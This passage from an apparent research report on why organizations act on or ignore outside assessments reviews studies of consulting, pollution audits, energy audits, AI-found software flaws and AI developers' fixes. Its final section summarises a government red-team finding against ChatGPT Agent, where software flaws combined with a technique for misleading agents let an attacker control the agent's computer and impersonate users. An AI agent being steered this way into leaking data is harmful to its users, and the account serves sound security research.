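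The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the weaker performance mainly to reduced communication. But Katz and Allen counted conversations and did not observe anyone rejecting an outside idea. Members of long-standing teams also talked less to each other, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps the teams' work had become routine.

Later research suggests that the attitude is common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Beating ‘Not Invented Here’ Syndrome* cites a survey of 565 innovation projects, of which only 16 percent were entirely free of it. Projects with more of it were less likely to succeed. The other 84 percent includes projects with even a little of the attitude, so the survey doesn't show that they rejected much that was useful.

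Some recipients never wanted the findings. Suppose a large customer requires the bank to show that outsiders have tested its chatbot. If the bank uses the report only symbolically, we should expect it to advertise the assessment but give nobody time to work through the findings.

Commercial deadlines can also keep a recipient from acting on a finding it takes seriously. Suppose repairing one flaw would delay the bank's launch by a month and cost it $3 million, but reduce the chance of a serious data leak from 10 percent to 2 percent. A leak would cost the bank $20 million and its customers another $30 million. The repair saves the bank an expected $1.6 million (8 percent of $20 million), which is less than it costs, so a bank that counts only its own losses will launch on time without it. If the bank also counted its customers' losses, the expected saving would be $4 million and the repair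 would be worth the delay. The bank's managers could understand the report fully and still make a choice that is bad for their customers.

Deadlines can also keep an organization from finishing a fix. In a questionnaire, Szulanski asked whether daily work pressure had left too little energy to solve remaining problems, and whether teams formed to help with a new practice had broken up because their members had other urgent tasks. A bank might sincerely promise to repair a flaw after launch and then assign the engineers to the next product.

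A written finding can later serve as proof that a company knew about a danger, so lawyers worried about liability may prefer a narrow assessment, a spoken report or no assessment at all. But once a written finding exists, ignoring it becomes riskier. If the bank expected a court to make it pay its customers' losses, the $4 million saving would go to the bank, and it would delay the launch. Fear of liability should therefore reduce the number of findings that outsiders put in writing, while raising the share of written findings that companies fix. This means a company could fix most of its written findings even though it had deliberately limited how much it learned.

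### Why managers may prefer an outsider's advice

Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, found that managers sometimes value outside knowledge above similar knowledge from colleagues. One of their two case studies concerned Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad buffet restaurants. When Zoopa was a small rival, Fresh Choice's managers admired its staff and copied its restaurant design and approach to service. After Fresh Choice bought Zoopa in 1997, they criticized Zoopa's managers and lost interest in learning from them. All three Zoopa general managers who had joined the company left within three months.

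The opposite happened in the other case, at Xerox. Researchers there developed an online document service called Documents.com, but the company eventually stopped funding it. When an outside firm, Impresse, offered something similar, Xerox sent two managers to consider a partnership or even a purchase. Together, the two cases make it less likely that Fresh Choice had simply learned everything Zoopa could teach.

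In one of Menon and Pfeffer's surveys, 110 business students read about two hotel managers with similar results. One had copied new services from another hotel in the same chain, and the other from a competitor. The students rated the manager who copied the competitor as more creative and competent, and gave that manager an average bonus of $57.10, compared with $42.31 for the other.

The researchers proposed two explanations. The first is that colleagues compete for promotion, so praising a colleague's idea helps a rival, whereas learning from another company looks enterprising. The second is that people see the flaws in their colleagues' ideas up close, while outside ideas arrive looking finished and seem special because they are harder to get. Experiments in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) support the first explanation. The more threatening people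 found a rival inside their organization, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge, but with outside rivals the pattern reversed. Both patterns weakened when people reflected on their own worth, an exercise called self-affirmation.

Menon and Pfeffer's 2003 research, which they call exploratory, concerns attractive ideas from competitors, whereas a red team criticizes something the recipient built. An engineer who accepts the finding may have to admit to a mistake, so concern for status could make the engineer less willing to accept it from an outsider.

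Senior managers who did not build the system are therefore likely to favor an outsider's report, especially if it supports something their own staff have already said. Distrust is more likely when the report goes to a long-established team and criticizes that team's work. The bank's executives may be impressed by a report that its chatbot team dismisses.

Closer contact may also have mixed effects. An assessor who works inside a developer for months can explain findings better, which should make them easier to turn into changes. But if Menon and Pfeffer are right about familiarity, the developer's staff will also start to notice the assessor's mistakes, and may come to treat the assessor's warnings like those of any other colleague.

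The preference for outsiders also means that an assessment can change a decision without adding any knowledge. Suppose the bank's own security staff reported a flaw and nobody repaired it, but a year later the red team reported the same flaw and the bank repaired it within a week. The bank's staff already had the expertise to find the flaw, and the red team added the authority to get it repaired.

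### Separating inability from unwillingness

Outsiders can easily confuse reluctance with a lack of understanding, because reluctant people rarely refuse openly. Szulanski lists foot dragging, passivity and feigned acceptance among the signs of low motivation. A manager who asks the red team for a third round of clarification may not understand the finding, or may be stalling until after the launch.

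The reason a bank has not fixed a flaw is clearest when somebody removes one obstacle and leaves the others in place. If the bank only lacked the ability to fix the flaw, it should accept when the red team offers a tested fix and an engineer to install it for free. A refusal suggests that the bank probably has another reason for keeping the flaw. The testers can also put pressure on the bank without offering help, for example by setting a date on which they will publish the finding. If the bank then repairs the flaw within days, it had the ability all along.

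Neither test is perfect. A bank unwilling to fix a problem might still accept free help, because the help removes most of the cost of repair. A bank unable to fix it alone might rush to hire a consultant if the findings were about to be published. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning similar organizations to receive help, a publication date, both or neither.

Without an experiment, comparing findings within one organization can help show why it leaves some flaws unrepaired. If it repairs technically difficult flaws that don't affect sales but leaves easy ones whose repair would remove a popular feature, it is probably unwilling to fix them. If it repairs easy flaws even when doing so reduces sales but leaves the difficult ones, it probably lacks expertise.

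The answer may also depend on the period considered. A bank that cannot reproduce an attack this month cannot repair the flaw in that time. If it has received similar findings for three years and could have afforded an engineer who understood them, its inability is partly its own choice. Lockout makes even this judgment uncertain, because the managers may have decided in good faith not to hire one.

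## Experiments on outside advice and outside auditors

Economists have run experiments with textile plants, polluting factories and local governments. The experiments compared how similar organizations behaved when they received different help or information, or when their auditors had different incentives. None of them concerned AI.

### Advice with and without help

In 2008 a team of economists hired an international consulting firm to give free advice to cotton-weaving companies near Mumbai. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reported the first results, and *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) described what the team found when it returned years later. The experiment covered 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms averaging about 270 employees.

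The advice covered 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as routine machine maintenance and stock tracking. The plants already collected a lot of information but rarely used it. Of the plants that later received extra help, 93 percent recorded quality defects, 29 percent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

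Consultants spent a month diagnosing every plant in the experiment and gave each one detailed recommendations. Some firms, chosen at random, then received another four months of help, in which a consultant worked with the plant's managers to introduce each practice and adjust it until employees could carry it out easily. Afterwards both groups received light advice, about a day and a half a month per plant, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. The control plants got recommendations and little else, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of adding help with implementation.

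By August 2010, the share of the 38 practices in use had risen by 37.8 percentage points in the plants that received help and by 12 points in the control plants, which received only the report. By 2011, the helped plants had introduced about 13 of the 28 practices they lacked at the start, and the control plants about 5 of 27. The report alone probably had some effect too, since more than 100 other plants in the area didn't change their practices on average. That comparison is weaker, though, because the researchers had not assigned those plants at random.

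After the changes, output in the helped plants rose 9.4 percent relative to the control plants, and productivity (output for a given amount of labor, equipment and materials) rose 16.6 percent. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each plant earned about $325,000 more a year. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, puts the normal price of the consulting at around $250,000, so a firm that paid full price would have recovered the cost within a year.

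Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not already made these changes mainly because they lacked information. But managers at the control plants also received a list of what was missing, so they at least knew that the practices existed. They may have doubted that the practices were worth the trouble, or not known how to introduce them. Many directors of the helped firms were also skeptical at first. The consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones once the results convinced the directors. Their help therefore made changes easier and also persuaded people to make them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

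Executives of the helped firms also copied practices, without consultants, to five other plants they owned, where the share in use rose by 17.5 percentage points. That was slightly more than the rise in the control plants after a month of outside diagnosis. With so few plants the difference could be chance, but success in a sister plant seems to have persuaded executives at least as much as an outsider's report.

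### What the plants kept

In 2017 the same consultants went back, and all 17 firms agreed to take part again. Both groups had lost some of their gains.

| Plants | Practices in use, 2008 | 2011 | 2017 | Share of the gain lost by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report plus four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% | 40% |
| Report only | 28% | 40% | 32% | 66% |

After adjusting for where each plant started, Bloom and colleagues found a gap of 20.6 points between the groups in 2011 and 19.7 points in 2017. The helped plants' decline was smaller than any of the researchers' and consultants' average forecasts, though every helped plant improved up to 2011 and then slipped back. In the published version of the follow-up, Bloom and colleagues (2020) reported that the experimental plants had dropped about half of the practices they adopted. The 40 percent in the table is a little lower, perhaps because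 it is net of the few practices that plants added.

The plants that received help dropped 16.7 percent of all practices between 2011 and 2017. The most common reason was a change of plant manager, which accounted for 9.9 of those percentage points. Plants dropped other practices because directors had become too busy with other business or because the firm had decided the practices weren't worth keeping.

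Plants kept the practices behind the quickest gains, including preventive maintenance and recording defects by type. No plant that adopted either one gave it up. They were more likely to abandon written procedures posted on walls, and daily meetings about defects, which took up managers' time. Practices already common in the area before the experiment also lasted better than unfamiliar ones.

The researchers suggest that some of the abandoned practices may have done more harm than good. In 2017 the helped firms ran more looms per employee than the control firms, and from this the researchers estimated that the helped firms' labor productivity was still about 35 percent higher. The estimate is rough because they could not afford to collect detailed production records again and there were only 17 firms.

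Measured uptake depends heavily on the date of the follow-up. Anyone who checked the helped plants a year after the consultants left would have found nearly all of the new practices in place. An AI developer that adopts a safety test after an outside assessment could likewise lose it when the manager who runs it changes jobs. Someone who counted responses soon after the assessment would record that test as a lasting change.

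### Auditors whom the audited factory chooses and pays

Unlike the consultants in Mumbai, an auditor who wants to be hired again may have a reason to hide a plant's problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's water and air, recommends improvements, and sends the report to both the factory and the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone other than the factory commissions the audit.

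Under the existing system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their numbers. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. The industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

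The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two regions. For about half of them, the researchers changed the terms of the audit:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
- In the second year they paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

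The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at ordinary factories, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For one air pollutant, suspended particles from boilers, auditors had reported 93 percent of ordinary factories as within the legal limit, but 59 percent were over it in the repeat measurements. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73 percent of the factories. A reading in that band looks plausible and attracts no attention.

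Of every 100 typical readings at ordinary factories, about 44 were really over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15 as over the limit. At factories under the new terms, about 38 were over the limit, and auditors reported about 33. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by roughly 80 percent. Some audit firms worked for both groups at once and reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

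Under the old terms, then, auditors left about two-thirds of the violations out of their reports. A factory could have fixed everything in its audit report, and so had a perfect rate of uptake, while remaining far over the limits. AI assessors who depend on a developer's goodwill, as Brundage and colleagues fear, could distort the developer's record of acting on findings in the same way.

The more honest audits also led the factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at factories under the new terms was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control factories contributed to this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

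Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which Duflo and colleagues explain by how the regulator punishes violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's utilities made up less than 10 percent of the regulator's actions when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but over 70 percent when it was more than 10 times the limit. An honest report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. These factories also had the most pollution to cut, which could explain part of the pattern.

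A shortage of expertise does not explain this result well. The researchers gave the factories no engineers and no help with repairs, and the heaviest polluters presumably knew roughly what they were releasing. The new information went to the regulator. The simpler explanation is that the factories feared penalties, though honest auditors may also have written better recommendations.

It is unclear whether the same reform would work for AI assessments. The experiment changed several of the auditors' terms at once, so it doesn't show that paying assessors from a central fund would be enough on its own. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect by itself, although the researchers did not randomize its timing. They doubt that higher pay without repeat measurements would have achieved much. Repeat measurements are easier for sulfur dioxide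 than for an AI model's tendency to deceive, and Gujarat had legal pollution limits and a regulator willing to enforce them.

The Gujarat figures can't be used to estimate how often AI assessors hide problems, though the incentive is similar. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms competing on price, while frontier AI has only a few assessors. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, but add that in the United States even very concentrated markets have not kept reports reliable without oversight.

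### City departments and the letters they had tested

Many American cities have worked with outside specialists to test "nudges", small changes in wording or design meant to influence what people do. A city might send half its residents the usual letter and the other half a reworded one, then compare how many respond. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 such randomized trials that 30 cities had run with a national nudge unit. The cities adopted a tested nudge after 27 percent of the trials, or about 20.

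That rate is low for such favorable conditions. The cities had agreed to the trials and helped run them, the evidence came from their own residents, and the change was often only a new version of a letter. In a 2023 draft, DellaVigna and colleagues describe the barriers to adoption as low compared with most settings.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted 25 percent of the nudges with negative estimated effects, almost the same as the overall rate. Some of those estimates may have been negative by chance, but a city that follows its evidence should still adopt far fewer of the nudges that seemed to do worse than the old letter. This is also a reason to be careful with uptake as a measure, because some of the advice that organizations take is bad.

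In the published study by DellaVigna and colleagues, staff capacity and the other main features of the cities did not strongly predict adoption either. An early draft lists the features they considered, including the city's "state capacity" (roughly, its government's ability to carry out policy) and whether the employee who had worked on the trial was still involved.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a message that the city already sent. The department could use the new wording the next time an existing message went out, but somebody had to decide to keep sending a new one. New letters also cost money to print and mail, so DellaVigna and colleagues looked separately at electronic messages, where an extra copy costs nothing. They found the same pattern and attributed it to organizational inertia rather than expense. The researchers and practitioners they asked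 for predictions had expected the evidence to matter more than it did.

Although the trials were randomized, the cities' decisions to adopt were not. A department that already sends a yearly letter may also have permanent staff for the task and a manager who cares about the results. These could explain its higher adoption rate even if the existing routine had no effect. The comparison of electronic messages rules out postage as an explanation, but not differences between departments. The weak result for capacity also calls for caution because, with only about 20 adoptions, the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

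If inertia is the cause, the form of a recommendation matters as much as its quality. A red team could propose a new review committee, or it could propose adding its attacks to the tests the developer already runs before every release. The second proposal should last longer, because the added tests would keep running until the developer decided to stop them. Researchers could check this by giving similar organizations the same finding and randomly assigning which form each one receives.

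### What Brazilian mayors did with research findings

The American cities mostly did not use the evidence they had. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether simply telling officials about evidence changes policy, in two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

The first experiment tested whether local leaders wanted research. Hjort and colleagues found that mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and revised their beliefs when they heard them. The officials valued studies with larger samples more, so they could judge at least one sign of quality. On average, they did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

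In the second experiment, the researchers invited a large group of mayors to a session at a national convention. According to Columbia Business School, the session included a presentation on sending taxpayers reminder letters and a printed summary to take home. When the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, hearing about the research had raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points, or 33 percent in relative terms. These figures imply a rise from about 30 percent to about 40 percent, so about three-quarters of the informed municipalities that sent reminders would have done so anyway.

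A gain of 10 points is still large for one session and a printed summary. The policy was simple, cheap and likely to bring in revenue, and the audience included the people with authority to adopt it. Information also helps most when a lack of it is the obstacle, and Brazil's mayors may have been hearing about reminder letters for the first time, whereas the American departments already knew their own results.

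### How the theory of absorptive capacity fares

None of these studies varied how much expertise organizations had, so none directly tests the theory's main prediction, that organizations with expert staff will act on more of what outsiders tell them. Several results provide indirect evidence about it.

The weaving plants fit the theory in some respects. They kept familiar practices better than unfamiliar ones, as we would expect if people learn most easily when new material relates to what they already know. Plants often dropped practices when a manager left, which suggests that much of their ability to use those practices depended on that manager. The Brazilian result also fits, since a city needs no special expertise to send a reminder letter.

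The results fit the lockout theory less well. If organizations that start with little expertise can't benefit from outside knowledge, the worst-managed plants should have gained least from the consultants, but Bloom and colleagues found no relationship between how well a plant was managed at the start and how much it improved. The helped firms also went on to buy more consulting with their own money, which suggests that one good experience can teach an organization to value outsiders. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the consultants supplied the missing expertise themselves for four months, but this implies that temporary help can get an organization past lockout, at least when the practices are fairly standard.

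The American cities are also weak evidence against the theory, because general government capacity is not the same as knowledge of behavioral trials, and the theory itself predicts that expertise matters little for a task as easy as rewording a letter. The cities are stronger evidence that a recipient can help produce a result, understand it, and still not use it. The Gujarat case also shows that a recipient can change its conduct without learning anything about its own operations, because someone with power over it has learned the truth.

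### From profitable advice to costly advice

The advice in Mumbai was free and made the plants richer, whereas safety advice often costs a company money or sales. Even with a consultant on site for months, the plants that received help introduced slightly under half of the practices they lacked. Half is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of how much costly advice organizations with similar expertise would follow, unless something else pushes them to act. Energy audits estimate a cost and a saving for each recommendation, so researchers can use them to study more closely how much price matters.

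Large AI developers differ from the weaving firms in ways that could raise the figure. Their staff often know the subject as well as the assessors do, so they should need less help to carry out a recommendation. Some also have a reputation for safety to protect. But part of the difficulty in Mumbai was that directors doubted the advice would work, and consultants overcame this by showing them a quick improvement in quality or stock. A safety measure rarely offers that kind of proof, because nobody sees the accident it prevented.

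The Gujarat experiment is the better guide to costly changes, because reducing pollution brought the factories no obvious profit. The dirtiest factories cut pollution anyway once honest audits reached a regulator likely to punish them. Factories only slightly over the limit received equally honest audits but changed little. A developer that commissions a confidential assessment, which no regulator will see, is more like the factories slightly over the limit than the ones that cleaned up.

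## Follow-up records from energy audits and software flaw reports

Since 1981 the US Department of Energy has kept a public record of what university engineers recommended to thousands of factories and whether the factories followed the advice. Researchers can use the record to study how price affects whether factories follow a recommendation, and whether factors unrelated to its quality, such as where it appears in the report, also have an effect.

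### How the energy audits work

The U.S. Department of Energy funds Industrial Assessment Centers at universities, which audit small and medium-sized manufacturers for free. A team of engineering students and faculty studies a plant's energy bills, visits the site, and sends the managers a report. The team might recommend fixing leaks in the compressed air system or installing more efficient lamps. Six to nine months later, the team phones the managers to ask which recommendations they have carried out.

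*Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analyzes 38,920 energy-saving recommendations made to 9,034 plants from 1981 to 2000. The plants adopted 53 percent of them. The average recommendation cost $7,400 to carry out and was expected to save about $5,600 a year, paying for itself in a little over a year. Around a fifth of the plants adopted all of their recommendations in the sample, and another fifth adopted none.

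The 53 percent figure probably overstates what the plants did. It relies on what managers said over the phone, and it includes projects they promised to finish within the next 12 months. Some plants counted as adopters after carrying out only part of a recommendation, such as half of the new lighting. The plants had also all agreed to an audit, so they may have cared more about energy than other plants did.

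Anderson and Newell couldn't tell how many of the projects would have gone ahead anyway, though comments in the database suggest that few would have happened soon without the audit. Some plant managers apparently used the audit's authority to persuade their superiors that a project they already knew about was profitable.

To qualify for the program, a plant could not have professional staff able to do the assessment. These plants still adopted about half of the advice, but this is only weak evidence against the theory of absorptive capacity, since most of the advice concerned specific, priced repairs. Because the program excludes plants that have experts, its records can't show whether those plants would have adopted more.

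### How much price matters

Anderson and Newell compared recommendations made to the same plant, so differences in plants' willingness to adopt recommendations could not explain the results. A 10 percent increase in a recommendation's cost lowered its chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10 percent increase in its yearly saving raised that chance by only 0.6 points. Together, the two changes leave the payback time the same, so in theory their effects should cancel out. Managers may give more weight to the cost because it is certain and immediate, or because larger sums need someone else's approval.

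The typical plant required an investment to pay for itself within about 1.2 years. For equipment that lasts ten years, this amounts to requiring a return of roughly 80 percent a year. Some managers may have suspected that the auditors' estimates were too optimistic.

Even so, adoption depended less on price than one might expect. Plants adopted only about two-thirds of the recommendations that would pay for themselves almost immediately, but 30 to 40 percent of those that would take nine years.

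The reasons plants gave only partly explain why they refused recommendations. Among 12,147 refusals with a recorded reason, the most common was that the plant was "still considering" the idea (27 percent). In about 7 percent, the plant said the project was too expensive at the start, and in another 7 percent it said it lacked the staff to analyze the project or carry it out. Plants said they disagreed with the recommendation in only 2.4 percent of these refusals. "Still considering" could mean a lack of time, a slow budget process or a polite refusal, so it's often unclear from the records whether a plant was unable or unwilling to act.

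### The order of the list

Muthulingam, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms*, studied a larger sample of 89,299 recommendations from the same program, of which plants adopted 50 percent. They examined whether a recommendation's position in the report affected adoption, and found that plants adopted just over half of the recommendations at the top of the list but only around 40 percent of those at the bottom.

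The auditors might have caused this pattern by putting their best ideas first. After adjusting for cost, savings and type of project, Muthulingam and colleagues estimated that moving a recommendation one place down lowered its chance of adoption by 1.0 percentage point. To try to remove the influence of the auditors' judgment, they made a second estimate using only the differences in position that they could predict from the order of the program's manual and from how often each center made a given recommendation. The estimated drop was then 5.5 points per place.

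The higher figure is hard to believe. It implies that moving a recommendation from first place to tenth would cut its chance of adoption by about 49 percentage points, several times the difference in the raw figures. For both the estimate and the raw figures to be right, later recommendations would need some large advantage that the data don't record. None of the eight centers that described their ordering to the researchers mentioned putting attractive recommendations last.

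The best evidence that order affects adoption comes from a much smaller comparison. Muthulingam and colleagues looked for reports with two recommendations of nearly the same type, where the later one cost less and saved more. Plants were still more likely to adopt the earlier one. Some plants may have been working down the list when the auditors phoned, but in that case the order still determined what they did first.

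Suppose an auditor makes a recommendation of average cost and savings, which has a 50 percent chance of adoption. The table applies Anderson and Newell's estimates to changes in cost, and Muthulingam and colleagues' estimates to changes in position on the list. This assumes that each place down the list has the same effect.

| Change to the recommendation | New chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| It costs 10 percent more | 49% |
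| It costs twice as much | 44% |
| It appears one place later | 49% (lower estimate) or 44.5% (higher estimate) |
| It appears five places later | 45% (lower estimate) or 23% (higher estimate) |

Even on the lower estimate, moving a recommendation five places down the list reduces the chance that a firm implements it nearly as much as doubling its cost does. Yet none of the centers expected the order to matter. One director told the researchers that "firms implement based on economic factors".

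The order of a report's recommendations mattered most when their payback times were similar. When payback times varied widely, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, perhaps because managers could easily see which projects were best. Findings about AI risks rarely come with a payback time or any other common measure, so their order could matter even more, though nobody seems to have tested this.

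Long reports did less harm than the researchers expected. Plants were no less likely to adopt a given recommendation when the list was longer, but each extra recommendation reduced the share of available savings they captured by about 1.1 percentage points. Plants with long lists seem to have favored smaller projects.

### Which manager deals with the auditors

Blass, Corbett and colleagues (2014), in *Top management and the adoption of energy efficiency practices*, obtained the job title of each plant's main contact for 752 audits by three centers. Plants whose contact was a senior operations manager, such as a vice president of manufacturing, adopted a share of the recommended savings 13.4 percentage points higher than plants with a more junior contact. Plants whose contact was an owner, chief executive or other senior manager without an operational role did not clearly differ from those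 with a more junior contact.

The difference was mostly in recommendations that required new equipment or changes to how the plant worked. A senior operations manager's involvement raised the chance that a plant would adopt one of these from 31 to 44 percent, but had no clear effect on whether plants adopted recommendations that staff could carry out during routine maintenance. These managers also accepted projects that took longer to pay off.

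A likely explanation is that disruptive changes need someone who both understands production and has the authority to alter it. A chief executive may not understand production well enough, and a maintenance supervisor may not have the authority. If the same is true of AI developers, an assessor would do better to deal with the head of the engineering group that built the system than with the chief executive or a junior safety researcher.

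However, only 41 of the audits had a senior operations manager as the contact, and nobody assigned the contacts at random. Plants that already cared about energy may have been more likely to choose such a manager as the contact. Blass and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they did not observe how any plant made its decisions.

### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

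An energy audit produces only a handful of recommendations, and they save the recipient money. Reports of security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, can be far more numerous now that AI has made flaws much easier to find, and fixing a flaw usually earns the software's maintainers nothing. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

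In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, so in this case the AI developer is the outside assessor. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, requires authorization to test closed-source software but mentions no such condition for open-source projects, so maintainers can receive findings they didn't request.

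Seven months later, the security firm VulnCheck published a harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It used Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings and their status. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 217 were marked as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The rest were 1,654 duplicates, 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, and 193 that it had not yet reported. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before publication.

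Anthropic also publishes a dashboard of totals, which lists more repairs. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 flaws disclosed to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. The two sets of figures give very different rates of uptake.

| Flaws fixed | Compared with | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 217 in the ledger | 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 0.6% |
| 217 in the ledger | 5,083 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed or received | 4.3% |
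| 629 on the dashboard | 5,087 flaws disclosed to maintainers | 12.4% |

The lowest rate is a misleading measure of how maintainers respond, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Most of the backlog was still with Anthropic, which said in October that it didn't have enough people to validate the findings.

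Publication delays probably explain much of the gap between 217 and 629. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after its disclosure window closes, the period that maintainers get to prepare a fix, and VulnCheck notes that the ledger is updated in infrequent batches. VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November and concluded that repairs were falling far behind. In May, however, the dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed flaws, or 6 percent, and by November the share with a known patch had doubled even though the number of reports had tripled.

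Many of the reports were also recent. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 flaws reported to maintainers, less than half the November figure, though some of the later additions may be older reports that Anthropic was slow to list. The energy auditors wait at least six months before asking about progress and accept a firm promise as adoption, whereas the ledger counts a flaw reported last week as unfixed. Comparing 12 percent with the factories' 53 percent would therefore be unfair to the maintainers.

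Neither count includes every repair that the project led to. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked VulnCheck's criticisms against the dashboard, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find flaws in their own products and patch them without telling anyone. Some of the counted repairs may also have nothing to do with Anthropic's report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched if a patch arrived after the report was sent, even if the maintainer learned of the flaw from someone else. In an earlier review, VulnCheck found several ledger entries whose patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. The many duplicates suggest that different people often find the same flaw.

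### What limits the maintainers

Maintainers know their own code, so most of the backlog is more likely due to a lack of time than a lack of expertise. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. As Leahy and Neary's objection implies, even an expert team can handle only so many reports a month.

False alarms take up some of that time. Outside reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they checked, but maintainers can also receive reports that no human has checked. Of 34 such reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Such rejections lower the rate of uptake even when they are justified, but data from one project can't show how common they are.

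In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the software of maintainers who sign up. Its reports come with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). That should reduce the work of turning a finding into a repair. But maintainers must work out which findings are real, so the service may not save them much time overall.

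Anthropic has moved faster on its own systems, where it employs the people who make the repairs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's count of resolved issues. The contrast suggests that employing the repairers helps, but an internal "issue" may be much easier to fix than a flaw in someone else's software, and the count is hard to interpret without the number of issues still open.

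Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will soon have 30 days before disclosure for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90. If they then repair reported flaws much sooner, many of the earlier delays probably occurred because they prioritized other work. If more flaws become public without a patch, the maintainers probably lacked the capacity to fix them. The overall rate could mislead here too, because maintainers might meet the new deadlines by neglecting flaws that other people reported.

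## AI developers' responses to security and safeguard flaws

Large AI developers, unlike most open-source maintainers, pay staff to fix their own products. In nearly all published cases where outsiders reported a flaw that one of these developers could reproduce, the developer responded with a fix, in one case within a day. But most of these accounts come from the developers, and fixing one flaw doesn't always prevent similar attacks.

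### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access, which helped its team learn how the system worked, and later red-teamed the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

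CAISI at first thought the flaws in OpenAI's product were harmless because other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. It later found that they were dangerous when combined with a technique for misleading AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

If the testers had stopped at their first conclusion, OpenAI would have had little reason to hurry. They kept working and produced a demonstration that was hard to dismiss, which required expertise in both conventional software security and AI.

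The repair was probably fast because the attack depended on an ordinary software flaw, which engineers can usually trace to particular code. Fixing that flaw would stop this attack even if the agent could still be misled. Making an agent impossible to mislead is much harder. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published the same month, reports that in tests without the product's other protections, the model resisted only 67 percent of one type of attempt to make it fetch and leak private data. OpenAI doesn't say which part of CAISI's attack it fixed, but it is unlikely to have made the agent impossible to mislead in a day.

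### Months of repeated testing

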